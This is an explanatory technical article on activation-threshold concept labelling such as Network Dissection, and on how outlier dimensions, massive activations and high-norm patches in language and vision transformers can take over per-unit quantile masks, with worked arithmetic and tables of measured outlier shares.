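# Outlier dimensions and massive activations in transformers, and what they do to concept labelling by activation threshold

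## How activation-threshold labelling works, and what counts as a unit in a transformer

A neural network computes thousands of intermediate numbers as it turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output. Activation-threshold labelling is a family of methods for attaching words to those numbers. An analyst picks one of the numbers, runs the network on many inputs, collects the inputs for which the number is unusually high, and looks for a concept they share. If the number is high mostly on pictures of lamps, the label is "lamp". Bau, Zhou and colleagues developed the best-known version in *Network Dissection* (2017) for convolutional networks, the image models that dominated computer vision at the time.

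This is harder in transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models. A few of a transformer's internal numbers are thousands of times larger than their neighbours, and they often occur at places with little content, such as the first word of a text, a full stop, or a patch of blank background. A method that equates "active" with "unusually high" may label those places. Whether it does depends on how often a given number is extreme, where in the network the analyst reads it, and how the analyst sets the threshold.

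Activation-threshold labelling assigns labels to units. Here, a unit is one scalar coordinate of the network's internal state, which may be a convolutional channel, a dimension of a transformer's residual stream or a feed-forward neuron (the last two are explained below). *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a broader definition that counts any scalar function of the input as a unit, including a chosen direction in a multidimensional space.

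### Network Dissection, step by step

The method starts with images in which people have already marked the concepts. Bau and colleagues merged five image collections into a data set named Broden, which has 1,197 concepts covering colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's front leg is labelled cat, leg and black.

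A convolutional unit is a small filter that slides across the image and gives one number at each stop, so that unit k and image x yield a coarse grid of numbers, the activation map A_k(x). The analyst pools the values a_k from every location of every map in the data set and finds the threshold T_k for which

P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005.

Each unit gets its own threshold, and by construction one location in two hundred exceeds it, whatever the unit responds to.

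The activation map is coarser than the annotation. Bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of the nearest grid values, stretches it to the annotation's resolution and gives a finer map S_k(x). Each grid value stays anchored at the centre of the image region that feeds it. The unit's mask M_k(x) then consists of all pixels where S_k(x) ≥ T_k. If L_c(x) is the set of pixels that carry concept c, the score is intersection over union (IoU), summed over the data set:

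IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|.

The sums include only images that have at least one label from the same category as c, because not every source collection has every type of label. A unit counts as a detector for c if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the analyst keeps the one with the highest IoU. The journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), uses the same method and cut-off.

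This example uses an invented, well-behaved unit with 1,000,000 pooled locations and ignores the interpolation. The unit's values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so the top-quantile threshold is 5.3 and 5,000 locations exceed it. Lamps cover 8,000 locations, including 2,000 of the active ones, so their IoU is 2,000 / (5,000 + 8,000 − 2,000), or 0.18. Chairs cover 40,000 locations, including 1,500 of the active ones, so their IoU is 1,500 / 43,500, or 0.034. The unit gets the label "lamp", and "chair" falls below the cut-off.

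An IoU of 0.18 looks poor by the standards of image segmentation, and the cut-off of 0.04 looks worse. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) objects that the cut-off comes without a justification and that even the best example unit reaches only about 0.3. The project page that Bau and colleagues maintain supports the second point, with scores between 0.058 and 0.293 for thirty selected units. If the invented unit's 5,000 active locations fell at random, about 40 would land on lamps and the IoU would be 0.003. To pass 0.04, the unit needs more than 500 of them on lamps. That is far above chance, but a "lamp detector" could still have nearly 90% of its active locations on something else. The fixed active share also limits which concepts can be assigned to a unit. A concept that covers more than an eighth of all locations cannot pass, even if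 every active location falls on it. For example, a wall label that covered 200,000 locations could reach an IoU of at most 5,000 / 200,000, or 0.025.

People accept many of the labels. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, human raters found 194 of 256 units interpretable. They judged the automatic label a fair description for 71% of those, compared with 91% for phrases written by other people. In the first layer, the figure for automatic labels was only 37%, which Bau and colleagues attribute to a lack of suitable colour and texture words in Broden.

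Some of the scores are weak because each label had to be a single word. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) kept the 0.5% threshold but let the label be a logical formula, such as "water or river, and not blue". In the final convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a later image network, the mean IoU of the best label rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. One unit labelled "bullring" responded to sports fields in general, apart from football fields.

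Freiesleben's other objection is more fundamental. He holds that a part of a network represents a concept only if it is active on instances of the concept and removing it damages the network's handling of that concept. IoU measures only the first condition. This limitation matters especially for units with extreme values, because deleting such a value can severely damage a model even though the value doesn't represent any concept a person would name.

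### What has to hold for the label to mean anything

The method pools activations from all locations into one distribution. This is reasonable in a convolutional network because the same filter runs at every location, so a value of 7 in a corner reflects the same match between filter and image as a value of 7 in the middle. Padding at the image border is a small exception. If some positions had systematically higher activations because of where they are, they would fill the top 0.5% regardless of their content.

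It also assumes that the upper tail reflects content. The label depends only on which locations fall in the top 0.5%, not on how the unit ranks the rest. This matters even for ordinary convolutional units. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports a test on 100 randomly chosen units, in which the mix of label categories shifts as the active share grows in steps from the top 0.5% to the top half. Larger masks favour larger concepts, but they also overlap more with small ones, so mask size alone does not account for the shift. The paper's explanation is that a unit responds to different concepts at different levels of activation. A Network Dissection label would then describe the extreme top of the unit's range and may not fit the rest.

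Validating IoU as a score does not show whether the activation mask is correct. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring an explanation by corrupting the concept labels. They deleted half of a concept's labels at random, or added labels to make the concept too broad, and checked whether the score fell. Only five scores passed both tests: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. But both tests change only the concept labels, not the activations. If extreme values have shifted the mask to the wrong positions, IoU will still accurately measure the overlap between that mask and the concept.

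Positions in the activation map also have to correspond to places in the input. Stretching the map over a photograph makes sense only if the value at each grid point represents that part of the photograph.

The threshold is one-sided, so the mask never includes a position where the unit has a large negative value. This doesn't matter for units that cannot fall below zero, such as those after the common ReLU function (which replaces negative numbers with zero), but many units in a transformer take both positive and negative values.

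### A transformer in outline

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In a language model, the tokens are words or parts of words, and a lookup table turns each into a vector of d numbers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. It usually adds a class token, which belongs to no patch and whose final vector is used as a summary of the image.

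From then on the network keeps one vector per token and repeatedly adds to it. This running vector is the residual stream. In the notation of Shangwen Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, who describe the design of the Llama family of language models, block i does the following to the matrix H of all token vectors:

H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(Norm(H_i)).

F_i is alternately an attention block and a feed-forward block, and Norm is a rescaling step. Blocks only add to the residual stream, so a large number that one block writes stays there until a later block adds its negative.

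Attention moves information between tokens. Each token's normalised vector yields a query, a key and a value, all shorter vectors. The match between one token's query and another's key sets a weight, a softmax function makes each token's weights sum to one, and the block's output for that token comes from the weighted average of the values. Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a large share of the weight regardless of what they mean. In a language model, a causal mask restricts every token to itself and the tokens before it. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, so its vector at each layer doesn't depend on the text that follows. Pooling it with the other tokens breaks the assumption that positions are comparable, even when there are no extreme values.

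The feed-forward block works on each token separately. In Llama it computes

F(h) = W_down · ( SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h) ),

where h is the normalised vector, the Ws are weight matrices, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth relative of ReLU. The entries of the vector inside the outer brackets are the feed-forward neurons. There are typically three or four times as many of them as there are dimensions in the residual stream.

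### Normalisation by token and normalisation by channel

Two rescaling steps are common in transformers. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) takes one token's vector h, with entries h_1 to h_d, and computes

LayerNorm(h)_j = γ_j (h_j − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β_j,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the d entries of that one vector, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ_j and β_j are learned numbers for each dimension. RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the offset:

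RMSNorm(h)_j = γ_j h_j / √((h_1² + … + h_d²) / d).

Shangwen Sun and colleagues write RMSNorm without the learned scale γ, since the next weight matrix can absorb that factor. The formula is then √d · h / ‖h‖, which gives every token's vector length √d, whatever its length was before.

Suppose d = 4 and γ = 1. A token with the vector (1, −1, 1, −1) has length 2, which equals √d, so RMSNorm leaves it unchanged. A token with (1, −1, 1, −100) becomes roughly (0.02, −0.02, 0.02, −2). The magnitude of its large entry is now almost √d, the maximum the formula permits, and its other entries have shrunk fifty-fold.

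Batch normalisation, the usual choice in convolutional networks after about 2015, runs the other way. For channel k it computes

BatchNorm(a_k) = γ_k (a_k − μ_k) / √(σ_k² + ε) + β_k,

with μ_k and σ_k² taken over many images and all locations, and fixed once training ends. Every location of the channel goes through the same straight-line function. When γ_k is positive the order of the locations stays as it was, so the top 0.5% contains the same locations before and after, and so does the mask, up to rounding. A per-unit quantile is indifferent to batch normalisation.

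LayerNorm and RMSNorm can change the labels, because they divide each token by a different number. In the small example, both tokens have the value 1 in the first dimension, so they tie. After RMSNorm, their values are 1 and 0.02. One extreme entry has changed its token's rank in every other dimension, which can change labels even for units that never take an extreme value.

### Where to read a unit

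An analyst labelling units in a transformer therefore has to specify where the activations are measured. One option is the residual stream, after a block has added its output and before the next normalisation. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) measures them at this point, where the extreme values appear at full size.

Units can also be taken from the normalised input to a block. This input has the same d dimensions as the residual stream, but before the learned scale is applied, no entry can exceed √d in magnitude. In Meta's language model LLaMA2-7B, Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that normalisation turns the tokens with extreme values into sparse vectors with two entries clearly different from zero. Little of what those tokens held in their other entries reaches the block.

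The neurons in the hidden layer of the feed-forward block are the closest equivalent to convolutional channels, since each has its own nonlinear function. The similarity matters because *Network Dissection* showed that labelling worked much better on AlexNet's own units than on arbitrary directions. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256 units of the last convolutional layer, replacing them with 256 mixtures that carry exactly the same information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

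The architecture gives no reason to expect a single dimension of the residual stream, such as dimension 1415, to represent a concept. A rotation does not change a vector's length, so RMSNorm in its γ-free form treats all directions alike, and the weight matrices on either side could absorb the rotation without changing the network's output. This makes it more striking that extreme values occur in a few fixed dimensions. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, are sceptical of feed-forward neurons too, because each can serve several functions. They study sparse autoencoder features instead. An auxiliary network learns these coordinates, and only a few are active on any token.

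### Where to put the threshold

Network Dissection's per-unit quantile is one of several ways to set the activation threshold. Mu and Andreas use it for images, but for a language task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, they count any value above zero as active because the neurons come after a ReLU. They discard neurons that are active on fewer than 500 of 10,000 sentence pairs.

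Others set the threshold at a fraction of the unit's largest value. Balcells and colleagues count a feature as active when it reaches 20% of its own maximum over 17.5 million tokens. They need a relative threshold because maxima differ so widely between features that a fixed one might exceed every activation of one feature and fall below nearly every activation of another. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) uses a stricter variant for a convolutional network. Images that reach 80% of a neuron's maximum are positive examples, images at or below 20% are negative examples, and those in between are excluded.

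An analyst can also set the threshold at the unit's mean plus some number of standard deviations, or pool the activations of all units in a layer and use a single quantile as the threshold for every unit. With the layer-wide threshold, a unit is no longer guaranteed to be active somewhere. A unit whose values are ten times smaller than its neighbours' may have no active positions, and a unit with very large values may account for most of them.

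These rules differ substantially even without outliers. Suppose the hypothetical unit described earlier, whose mean and standard deviation are both 1, has a largest value of 13.8.

| Rule | Threshold | Active locations out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% of the unit's own values | 5.3 | 5,000 |
| 20% of the unit's maximum | 2.8 | about 63,000 |
| 50% of the unit's maximum | 6.9 | about 1,000 |
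| 80% of the unit's maximum | 11.0 | about 16 |
| Mean plus three standard deviations | 4.0 | about 18,000 |

A threshold set as a fraction of the maximum depends on one observation. The mean and the standard deviation depend on all values, the mean in proportion to their size and the standard deviation in proportion to their size squared. A quantile depends only on how many values lie above it, not how far above it they lie.

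### Outlier dimensions, massive activations and high-norm patches

Papers use "outlier" to mean a column of numbers, a single number or a whole token, and each kind affects a threshold differently.

An outlier dimension is a residual-stream dimension whose values are unusually large on many or most tokens. Mingjie Sun and colleagues apply a criterion from Dettmers and colleagues, who encountered such dimensions in 2022 while compressing language models. The dimension's magnitude must exceed 6.0 on more than 6% of tokens and in more than 25% of layers, and this must hold on more than 90 of 100 test sequences. Some researchers call these dimensions "outlier features".

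A massive activation is a single value at one dimension and one token. Mingjie Sun and colleagues require its magnitude to be above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer's hidden state, a definition they call loose. The tokens with massive activations, which Shangwen Sun and colleagues call spike tokens, are most often the first token or a delimiter such as a full stop or a line break.

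Massive activations need not occur in outlier dimensions. Mingjie Sun and colleagues checked two LLaMA2 models and found that none of the dimensions with massive activations met the Dettmers criterion for outlier dimensions. MAE ViT-L, a vision transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of images, has one dimension that is similarly large on all tokens, but it has no massive activations.

A high-norm patch is a patch token in a vision transformer whose whole vector is far longer than most others. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) described them in DINOv2, an image model that Meta trained without labels. Most DINOv2 patch vectors have a length between 0 and 100, but a small separate group is much longer. Darcet and colleagues set the cutoff at 150 by hand and warned that the right value can differ between models. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*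 (2026) uses the 98th percentile of each model's own lengths instead, which makes models easier to compare. But the number of patches above that cutoff can't show whether a model has a separate high-norm group, because the rule labels 2% of tokens "high-norm" in every model, including ones like the original DINO, in which Darcet and colleagues saw no such group.

High-norm patches cast doubt on the assumption that each token position corresponds to a place in the image. Darcet and colleagues found that these tokens hold less information than other patches about their own pixels and their position in the image, so a mask drawn at their location may have little to do with what the photograph shows there. They addressed this by adding registers, extra tokens tied to no patch, which take over the role of the high-norm patches.

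Length is a property of the whole vector, though, and a threshold is applied to one unit at a time. A vector can be long because one entry is very large or because hundreds are moderately large, and only the first case requires a massive activation. High-norm tokens and massive activations do seem to be connected. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found massive activations in DINOv2 at fixed dimensions and varying patches, and *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces high-norm tokens to a small set of neurons that write the large values into them. But the units with extreme values can't be identified from a list of high-norm patches, and labelling requires knowing which units they are.

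## Measurements of where the extreme values sit and how many there are

Whether extreme values disturb a label depends largely on the outlier share, ρ, which is the fraction of pooled positions where a given unit has an outlying value. Researchers seldom report ρ directly. They have usually counted extreme values per text, affected dimensions per model or high-norm vectors per image, often to help compress models or clean up attention maps. An analyst has to work out ρ from those counts and the input length, but the counts for some widely used models are too vague for this.

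### Massive activations in language models

Mingjie Sun and colleagues surveyed 23 language models from seven families. They started with short sentences, then ran models on 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens from RedPajama, an open collection of training text, and recorded the residual stream after every layer.

In LLaMA2-7B, a sentence of about ten tokens gives a hidden state of about 40,000 numbers, at most four of which are massive activations. The four largest magnitudes in one hidden state were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2 and 99% of the values were below about 1.1. The massive activations occur only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. A text with neither a full stop nor a line break has just two.

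The magnitude 2,622 is about 1.7 times 1,547, and 802 is about 1.7 times 477. This fits Shangwen Sun and colleagues' description of massive activations in general, in which the affected dimensions spike on the same tokens and in nearly fixed proportions. Dimensions 1415 and 2533 therefore have the same outlier share.

They need not have the same mask, though, because the values can be positive or negative. Averaged over the 100 sequences, the two largest massive activations are +2,557 and −1,507 in LLaMA2-7B, and −1,278 and −788 in LLaMA2-13B. A one-sided threshold can pick up only the positive value in LLaMA2-7B and neither value in LLaMA2-13B. The values also vary little between texts, with a standard deviation of 141 around 2,557 and only 15 around −1,278. They form a tight cluster far from the unit's other values, so their order within the cluster gives little information about the text.

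Some models have a clear gap between massive and merely large values. In LLaMA2-13B, the second-largest magnitude is 781 and the third is 51. The gap is less clear in LLaMA2-7B, where the fifth-largest magnitude is 157, nearly 800 times the median, but Mingjie Sun and colleagues don't count it as massive. In Mixtral-8x7B, the magnitudes decline gradually from 7,100 to 5,296, 1,015, 468 and 303, and the tenth is still 183, so the number of massive activations depends on the threshold used to define them. The largest values in the survey, above 15,000, come from LLaMA2-70B.

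Each model has its massive activations in a few fixed dimensions, but models differ in which tokens carry them:

- In LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the first token does.
- In LLaMA2-7B and its chat version, the first full stop or line break does too.
- In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, so do other delimiters, such as commas, and some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and", "from" and "of".

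LLaMA2-70B even has massive activations on some number tokens, such as "0" and "2", though not on all of them.

For a model that spikes only on the first token, ρ in a 4,096-token sequence is 1/4,096, or 0.024%. If the model also spikes on one delimiter, ρ doubles to 0.049%. Shorter sequences have the same number of spike tokens, so ρ is higher. With one and two spike tokens, it is 0.2% and 0.4% at 512 tokens, 0.8% and 1.6% at 128 tokens, and 5% and 10% for 20-token sentences. An analyst can therefore change ρ a hundredfold by cutting the same corpus into smaller pieces.

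Mingjie Sun and colleagues give no count per sequence for the models that also spike on commas and function words, though these are the language models in which spikes are most common. They do note that in 4,096-token inputs to Mixtral-8x7B, the spike tokens are mostly in the early part. Counting every comma and every "and" in a text would therefore overstate the share of tokens that spike, probably by a lot.

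In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations appear in the output of layer 2, stay almost the same size until layer 30 of 32, and then fade. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found a matching pattern when they counted attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so that layer 2 ends with block 4. Block 4 introduces the values, and block 62 of 64 cancels them. In Alibaba's newer Qwen3 8B, the values arise in block 14 and disappear in blocks 70 and 72 of 72. An analyst who reads only the final output of such a model may therefore see no massive activations.

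Adding a start-of-text marker or instruction-tuning a model generally changes its massive activations little. Many language models use such a marker, but Mingjie Sun and colleagues left it out of their main experiments. Adding it did not change the positions or dimensions of the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B and 13B, but in Mixtral-8x7B some of them moved to the marker. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a language model into a chat assistant, also left positions and values largely unchanged, except that line breaks in Mixtral-8x7B no longer had massive activations.

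### Almost any word spikes in first position

Texts tend to open with capitalised words, articles and quotation marks, so spikes on first tokens could be a response to those kinds of words. To test this, Shangwen Sun and colleagues placed each token in the vocabulary (all the tokens a model can read) in first position and checked whether it became a spike token.

Nearly all vocabulary items spiked in all seven models. The rate ranged from 98.40% in the two Qwen2.5 models to 99.93% in the two Qwen3 models. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 items spiked (99.65%), and in Llama 3 8B, 127,956 of 128,256 did (99.77%). The exceptions were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose vectors had hardly changed from their random starting values.

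This is strong evidence that position causes the spike on the first token and that the word's identity has almost no influence. A label based on those spikes would describe how the texts in the data set begin. The probe is less informative about later positions. Shangwen Sun and colleagues say that the same tokens "rarely" spike there but give no figure, so the probe doesn't show how often later tokens spike in models that spike on many delimiters.

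### Dimensions that are large on many tokens

Outlier dimensions have a far higher ρ than dimensions with massive activations. The Dettmers criterion requires extreme values on at least 6% of tokens, which is more than 120 times the share of spike tokens in a 4,096-token text in LLaMA2-7B. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that 10 of the 4,096 dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 of the 5,120 in LLaMA2-13B meet the criterion.

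None of these dimensions has massive activations, although the definitions allow it. The 6% is a lower bound. Mingjie Sun and colleagues describe outlier dimensions as large on most tokens but don't give the share for each dimension. The criterion uses magnitudes, so some of the large values may be negative.

The separation is less clear in GPT-2. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found that specific dimensions in GPT2-Medium have outlying values at all token positions, with the most extreme values on the first token. These dimensions were the same whatever the input. Mingjie Sun and colleagues, using a stricter test, class GPT-2 among the models with massive activations on the first token only. The two findings are compatible if a GPT-2 dimension can be large at every position but meet the stricter test only on the first token.

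Kaul and colleagues also measured models they trained themselves. In a GPT-2-style model with 130 million parameters and standard training, the maximum magnitude, averaged over layers, was about 7,000 for the first token and 1,000 for the other tokens. In a Llama-style model of the same size, the maximums were about 4,600 and 1,600. The maximum for the other tokens could come from a single full stop, so these numbers don't show that ordinary tokens are affected.

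Kurtosis is more useful here. It measures how much a few extreme entries dominate a vector, and it is about 3 for normally distributed entries. In the GPT-2-style model, the average kurtosis was 515 for the first token and 142 for the others. Both averages are far above 3, though the values for individual tokens can differ from the average.

A few dimensions with large values can also distort comparisons between whole vectors. According to Mingjie Sun and colleagues, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) observed magnitudes up to 3,000 in the penultimate layer of GPT-2 and found that a few such dimensions dominate several standard similarity measures.

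A single extreme entry can dominate cosine similarity, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by both lengths. Two unrelated vectors of 768 entries, the width of the smallest GPT-2, have a similarity near zero when every entry has magnitude 1. If the same entry in both is set to 100, the similarity rises to about 0.93, because that entry contributes 10,000 to a squared length of 10,767. This affects methods that group tokens by the similarity of their vectors. Activation-threshold labelling avoids this particular problem because it handles each unit separately.

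### Feed-forward neurons

In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched the hidden layer of the feed-forward block for extreme values. They ran LLaMA2-7B on 100 RedPajama sequences of 2,048 tokens and flagged every value more than 1,000 times the mean magnitude.

Extreme values do occur there, but in fewer layers than in the residual stream. They appear only in a small set of neurons in a few early and late layers, on the first token and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. The middle layers have none this large. An and colleagues report that the affected positions are exactly the same as those of the extreme values in the residual stream. If there are two such positions per sequence, as Mingjie Sun and colleagues found for this model, ρ for an affected neuron is about 0.1% at 2,048 tokens.

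This pattern may not hold in other models. Outliers are more dispersed in OPT-6.7B, which has a simpler feed-forward block with ReLU, while the extreme neuron values in deep layers are more pronounced in LLaMA3-8B and Falcon-7B.

The cut-off also limits what the search can rule out. A neuron whose value on the first token is 20 times its usual level would fall far short of a factor of 1,000, but that value could still rank at the top of the neuron's own distribution, and a per-unit quantile depends only on rank. So although the search flagged no values in the middle layers, this doesn't show that first tokens stay out of the masks there. Settling that would require counting how often first tokens and delimiters fall in each neuron's top 0.5%.

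### Vision transformers

In images, the extreme values have no fixed position. Darcet and colleagues measured the length of every patch vector at the output of DINOv2 ViT-g, the largest model in its family, over a small set of images. They found that 2.37% of the vectors were longer than 150, or about six patches in an image of 16 × 16 patches. These patches closely resemble their neighbours and often lie in uniform background, so their positions vary with the image.

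High-norm patches begin to stand out around layer 15 of 40, and they appear only after about a third of training. Darcet and colleagues compared six sizes of DINOv2 and saw them only in the largest three (Large, Huge and giant). They also saw outliers in the smaller "Base" versions of OpenCLIP, which is trained to match images with captions, and DeiT-III, which is trained to classify labelled images, so size cannot be the whole explanation. They could not determine which aspects of training were responsible.

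*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* tests how far these findings generalise, using 5,000 validation images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It confirms the high-norm patches in the largest DINOv2 model and in other large models, but also finds them in models as small as DeiT3-S. OpenCLIP-B has longer vectors than the much larger OpenCLIP-H. The original DINO and the two smaller DINOv2 models tested, S and B, have no high-norm patches. The link with size therefore holds within DINOv2 but not in other families.

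The 2026 study also includes two hierarchical designs, PVT and Swin. PVT lowers the image resolution in stages, and Swin restricts attention to local windows. All the versions whose maps the study shows have fewer than 90 million parameters. In every PVT model except the smallest, the vector lengths fall into two separate groups, as in DINOv2. Swin also has long vectors, but they cluster on coherent parts of the image instead of occurring as isolated patches.

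The association between high norm and redundant patches is clear in DINOv2-G, DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B, slight in Swin-S and absent in PVT-b2. An analyst therefore cannot assume that the high-norm patches of an unfamiliar model lie in blank background.

The two studies appear to disagree about DINOv2 ViT-L. Darcet and colleagues list it among the model sizes with outliers, but in the 2026 study its map of vector lengths lacks the strong artefact seen in its attention map. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found massive activations in the later layers of DINOv2 ViT-L but not in the output of its final layer. This may explain part of the disagreement, because the 2026 study measured length at that output. Inspecting the output alone can miss extreme values that were present a layer earlier.

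Mingjie Sun and colleagues counted single values instead of long vectors. They found fewer than four massive activations per image in the penultimate layers of DINOv2 ViT-L and the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L. CLIP ViT-L divides its image into 256 patches and adds a class token, so massive activations can affect at most three of 257 tokens, or 1.2%. The values first appear at layer 13 of 24. In a giant DINOv2 trained with registers, the massive activations occur only on one specific register, so they affect no patches. The uniformly large dimension of MAE ViT-L, mentioned earlier, is number 927.

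The only measured share for high-norm patches is 2.37% of tokens, at the output of one model. The 2026 study's percentile cutoff cannot provide another measurement. The 2.37% is also a unit's ρ only if that unit is extreme on all high-norm patches and on no others.

The table gives the share of tokens for each kind of outlier. Where it lists a sequence length, the share is the number of spike tokens divided by that length.

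| Model | Kind of outlier | Dimensions affected | Tokens affected | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | Massive activations | 2100 and 4743 | First token | 0.02% at 4,096 tokens, 0.8% at 128 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Massive activations | 1415 and 2533 | First token, first full stop or line break | 0.05% at 4,096 tokens, 1.6% at 128 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Massive activations | 2070 and 3398 | First token, delimiters, some words such as "and" | No count available |
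| Llama 3 8B | Massive activations | 788, 1384 and 4062 | First token, for 99.77% of the vocabulary | At least 0.02% at 4,096 tokens in nearly all texts |
| LLaMA2-7B | Extreme feed-forward neurons | A small set in a few early and late layers | First token and tokens with little meaning | About 0.1% at 2,048 tokens, if two per sequence |
| LLaMA2-7B and 13B | Outlier dimensions | 10 and 25 | Many or most | More than 6% |
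| GPT2-Medium | Outlier dimensions | A few, the same for every input | All positions, most extreme on the first | Close to 100% |
| CLIP ViT-L | Massive activations | A few, the same for every image | Varying patches | At most 1.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-g | High-norm patches | No count available | Patches similar to their neighbours | 2.37% |
| MAE ViT-L | Outlier dimension | 927 | All | 100% |

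## The arithmetic of thresholds: when outliers capture the top quantile and when they do not

Network Dissection sets each unit's threshold so that the unit is active on 0.5% of its pooled positions. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) still describe this as the common choice. Outliers take up this 0.5% first because they are the unit's largest values. If they make up at least 0.5% of the positions, the mask contains no ordinary positions.

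The derivations below are original arithmetic, not published results. Named sources supply the measured inputs, and the other numbers are assumptions.

### The capture condition

Let α be the quantile share, 0.005 in Network Dissection, and let ρ be the unit's outlier share. Suppose all the outliers are positive and larger than any of the unit's ordinary values. In a ranking of the unit's N pooled values from largest to smallest, the ρN outliers come first, and the threshold T falls after the first αN values.

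If ρ ≥ α, the outliers capture the threshold. The mask then contains only outliers, and the label depends on them alone.

If ρ < α, the mask contains every outlier plus the largest (α − ρ)N ordinary values. Outliers make up a fraction ρ/α of the mask, and the share of ordinary values above T is

(α − ρ) / (1 − ρ).

For the invented lamp unit, whose ordinary values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the threshold T is 5.30 without outliers. T rises to 5.35 when the outlier share ρ is 0.024% (one token in 4,096), to 5.8 at 0.2%, and to 6.9 at 0.4%. The threshold therefore changes little until ρ gets close to α.

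These formulas depend only on an outlier's rank, so a value of 10 on the first token distorts this unit's labelling as much as a value of 2,557, provided that ordinary tokens stay below 10. In LLaMA2-7B, only two of 4,096 residual-stream dimensions have massive activations, so they affect few labels when the threshold is a per-unit quantile. That count excludes any dimensions with merely large values on the same tokens, which could distort labels in the same way.

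Capture is also less serious when ρ is close to 100%. If a dimension equals 50 plus a small content-dependent amount on every token, all its values look like outliers, but the constant 50 doesn't change their order, so the top 0.5% is the same as it would be without the offset. Capture is a problem when the highest group of values is high for some reason other than content. In GPT2-Medium, some dimensions are large at every position and largest on the first token, so their relevant ρ is the share of tokens that are first in their sequence.

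### The critical text length

Suppose a language model produces k outliers per text in a given unit, and the texts are n tokens long. Then ρ = k/n, and the outliers capture the threshold when

n ≤ k/α.

With one spike per text and a 0.5% threshold, the critical length is 200 tokens. With two spikes, as in LLaMA2-7B when the text contains a full stop or line break, it is 400. Tightening the threshold to 0.1% raises these lengths to 1,000 and 2,000, so an analyst who does this to get cleaner examples makes capture more likely.

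In a 4,096-token text, one spike takes up 4.9% of the mask, but many texts are shorter. Balcells and colleagues ran GPT-2-small on batches of 32 × 128 tokens. At that length, one spike per sequence makes up 0.78% of the tokens, so a 0.5% quantile on a spiking dimension would select only first tokens. This is not a criticism of their results, since they studied sparse autoencoder features with a different threshold rule.

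Studies of neurons in text often use even shorter inputs. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) describes the usual set-up as a data set of sentences, with an activation for each neuron on each token. If the sentences average 20 tokens and the model reads them one at a time, 5% of all tokens are first tokens. If a unit spikes on first tokens, its 0.5% mask would contain a tenth of them and no other tokens.

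When texts vary in length, ρ depends on their mean length. For example, a corpus of 900 sentences of 20 tokens each and 100 documents of 4,000 tokens each has 418,000 tokens, or 418 per text on average. One spike per text gives ρ = 0.24%, so outliers fill 48% of the mask. The sentences contribute 4% of the tokens but 90% of the outliers.

If every text begins with the same start-of-text marker, the marker's value is identical in all of them, apart from rounding, because the first token attends only to itself. Suppose the marker carries the spike and the texts are 128 tokens long. The markers then make up 0.78% of the pool, and the threshold T falls within this block of tied values. Bau and colleagues define T with a strict inequality but build the mask from all values greater than or equal to T. If T equals the tied value, their mask includes every marker, whereas a strict inequality would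 select nothing.

### Class tokens and image patches

A vision transformer that cuts a 224 × 224 image into 16 × 16 patches has 196 patch tokens and usually one class token. Class tokens are then 1/197 of the pool, or 0.51%. If a unit's value is always higher on the class token than on any patch, class tokens fill the unit's entire top 0.5%. With 10,000 images, there are 10,000 class tokens for 9,850 places. Class tokens don't correspond to locations in the image, so the unit has an empty mask and an IoU of zero for every concept.

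With 256 patches and a class token, the class token makes up 0.39% of positions. That is no longer enough to capture the threshold, but it fills 78% of the top 0.5%. This leaves the patches an active share of 0.11% instead of 0.5%, and an analyst who looks only at the image masks may not notice why they are so small.

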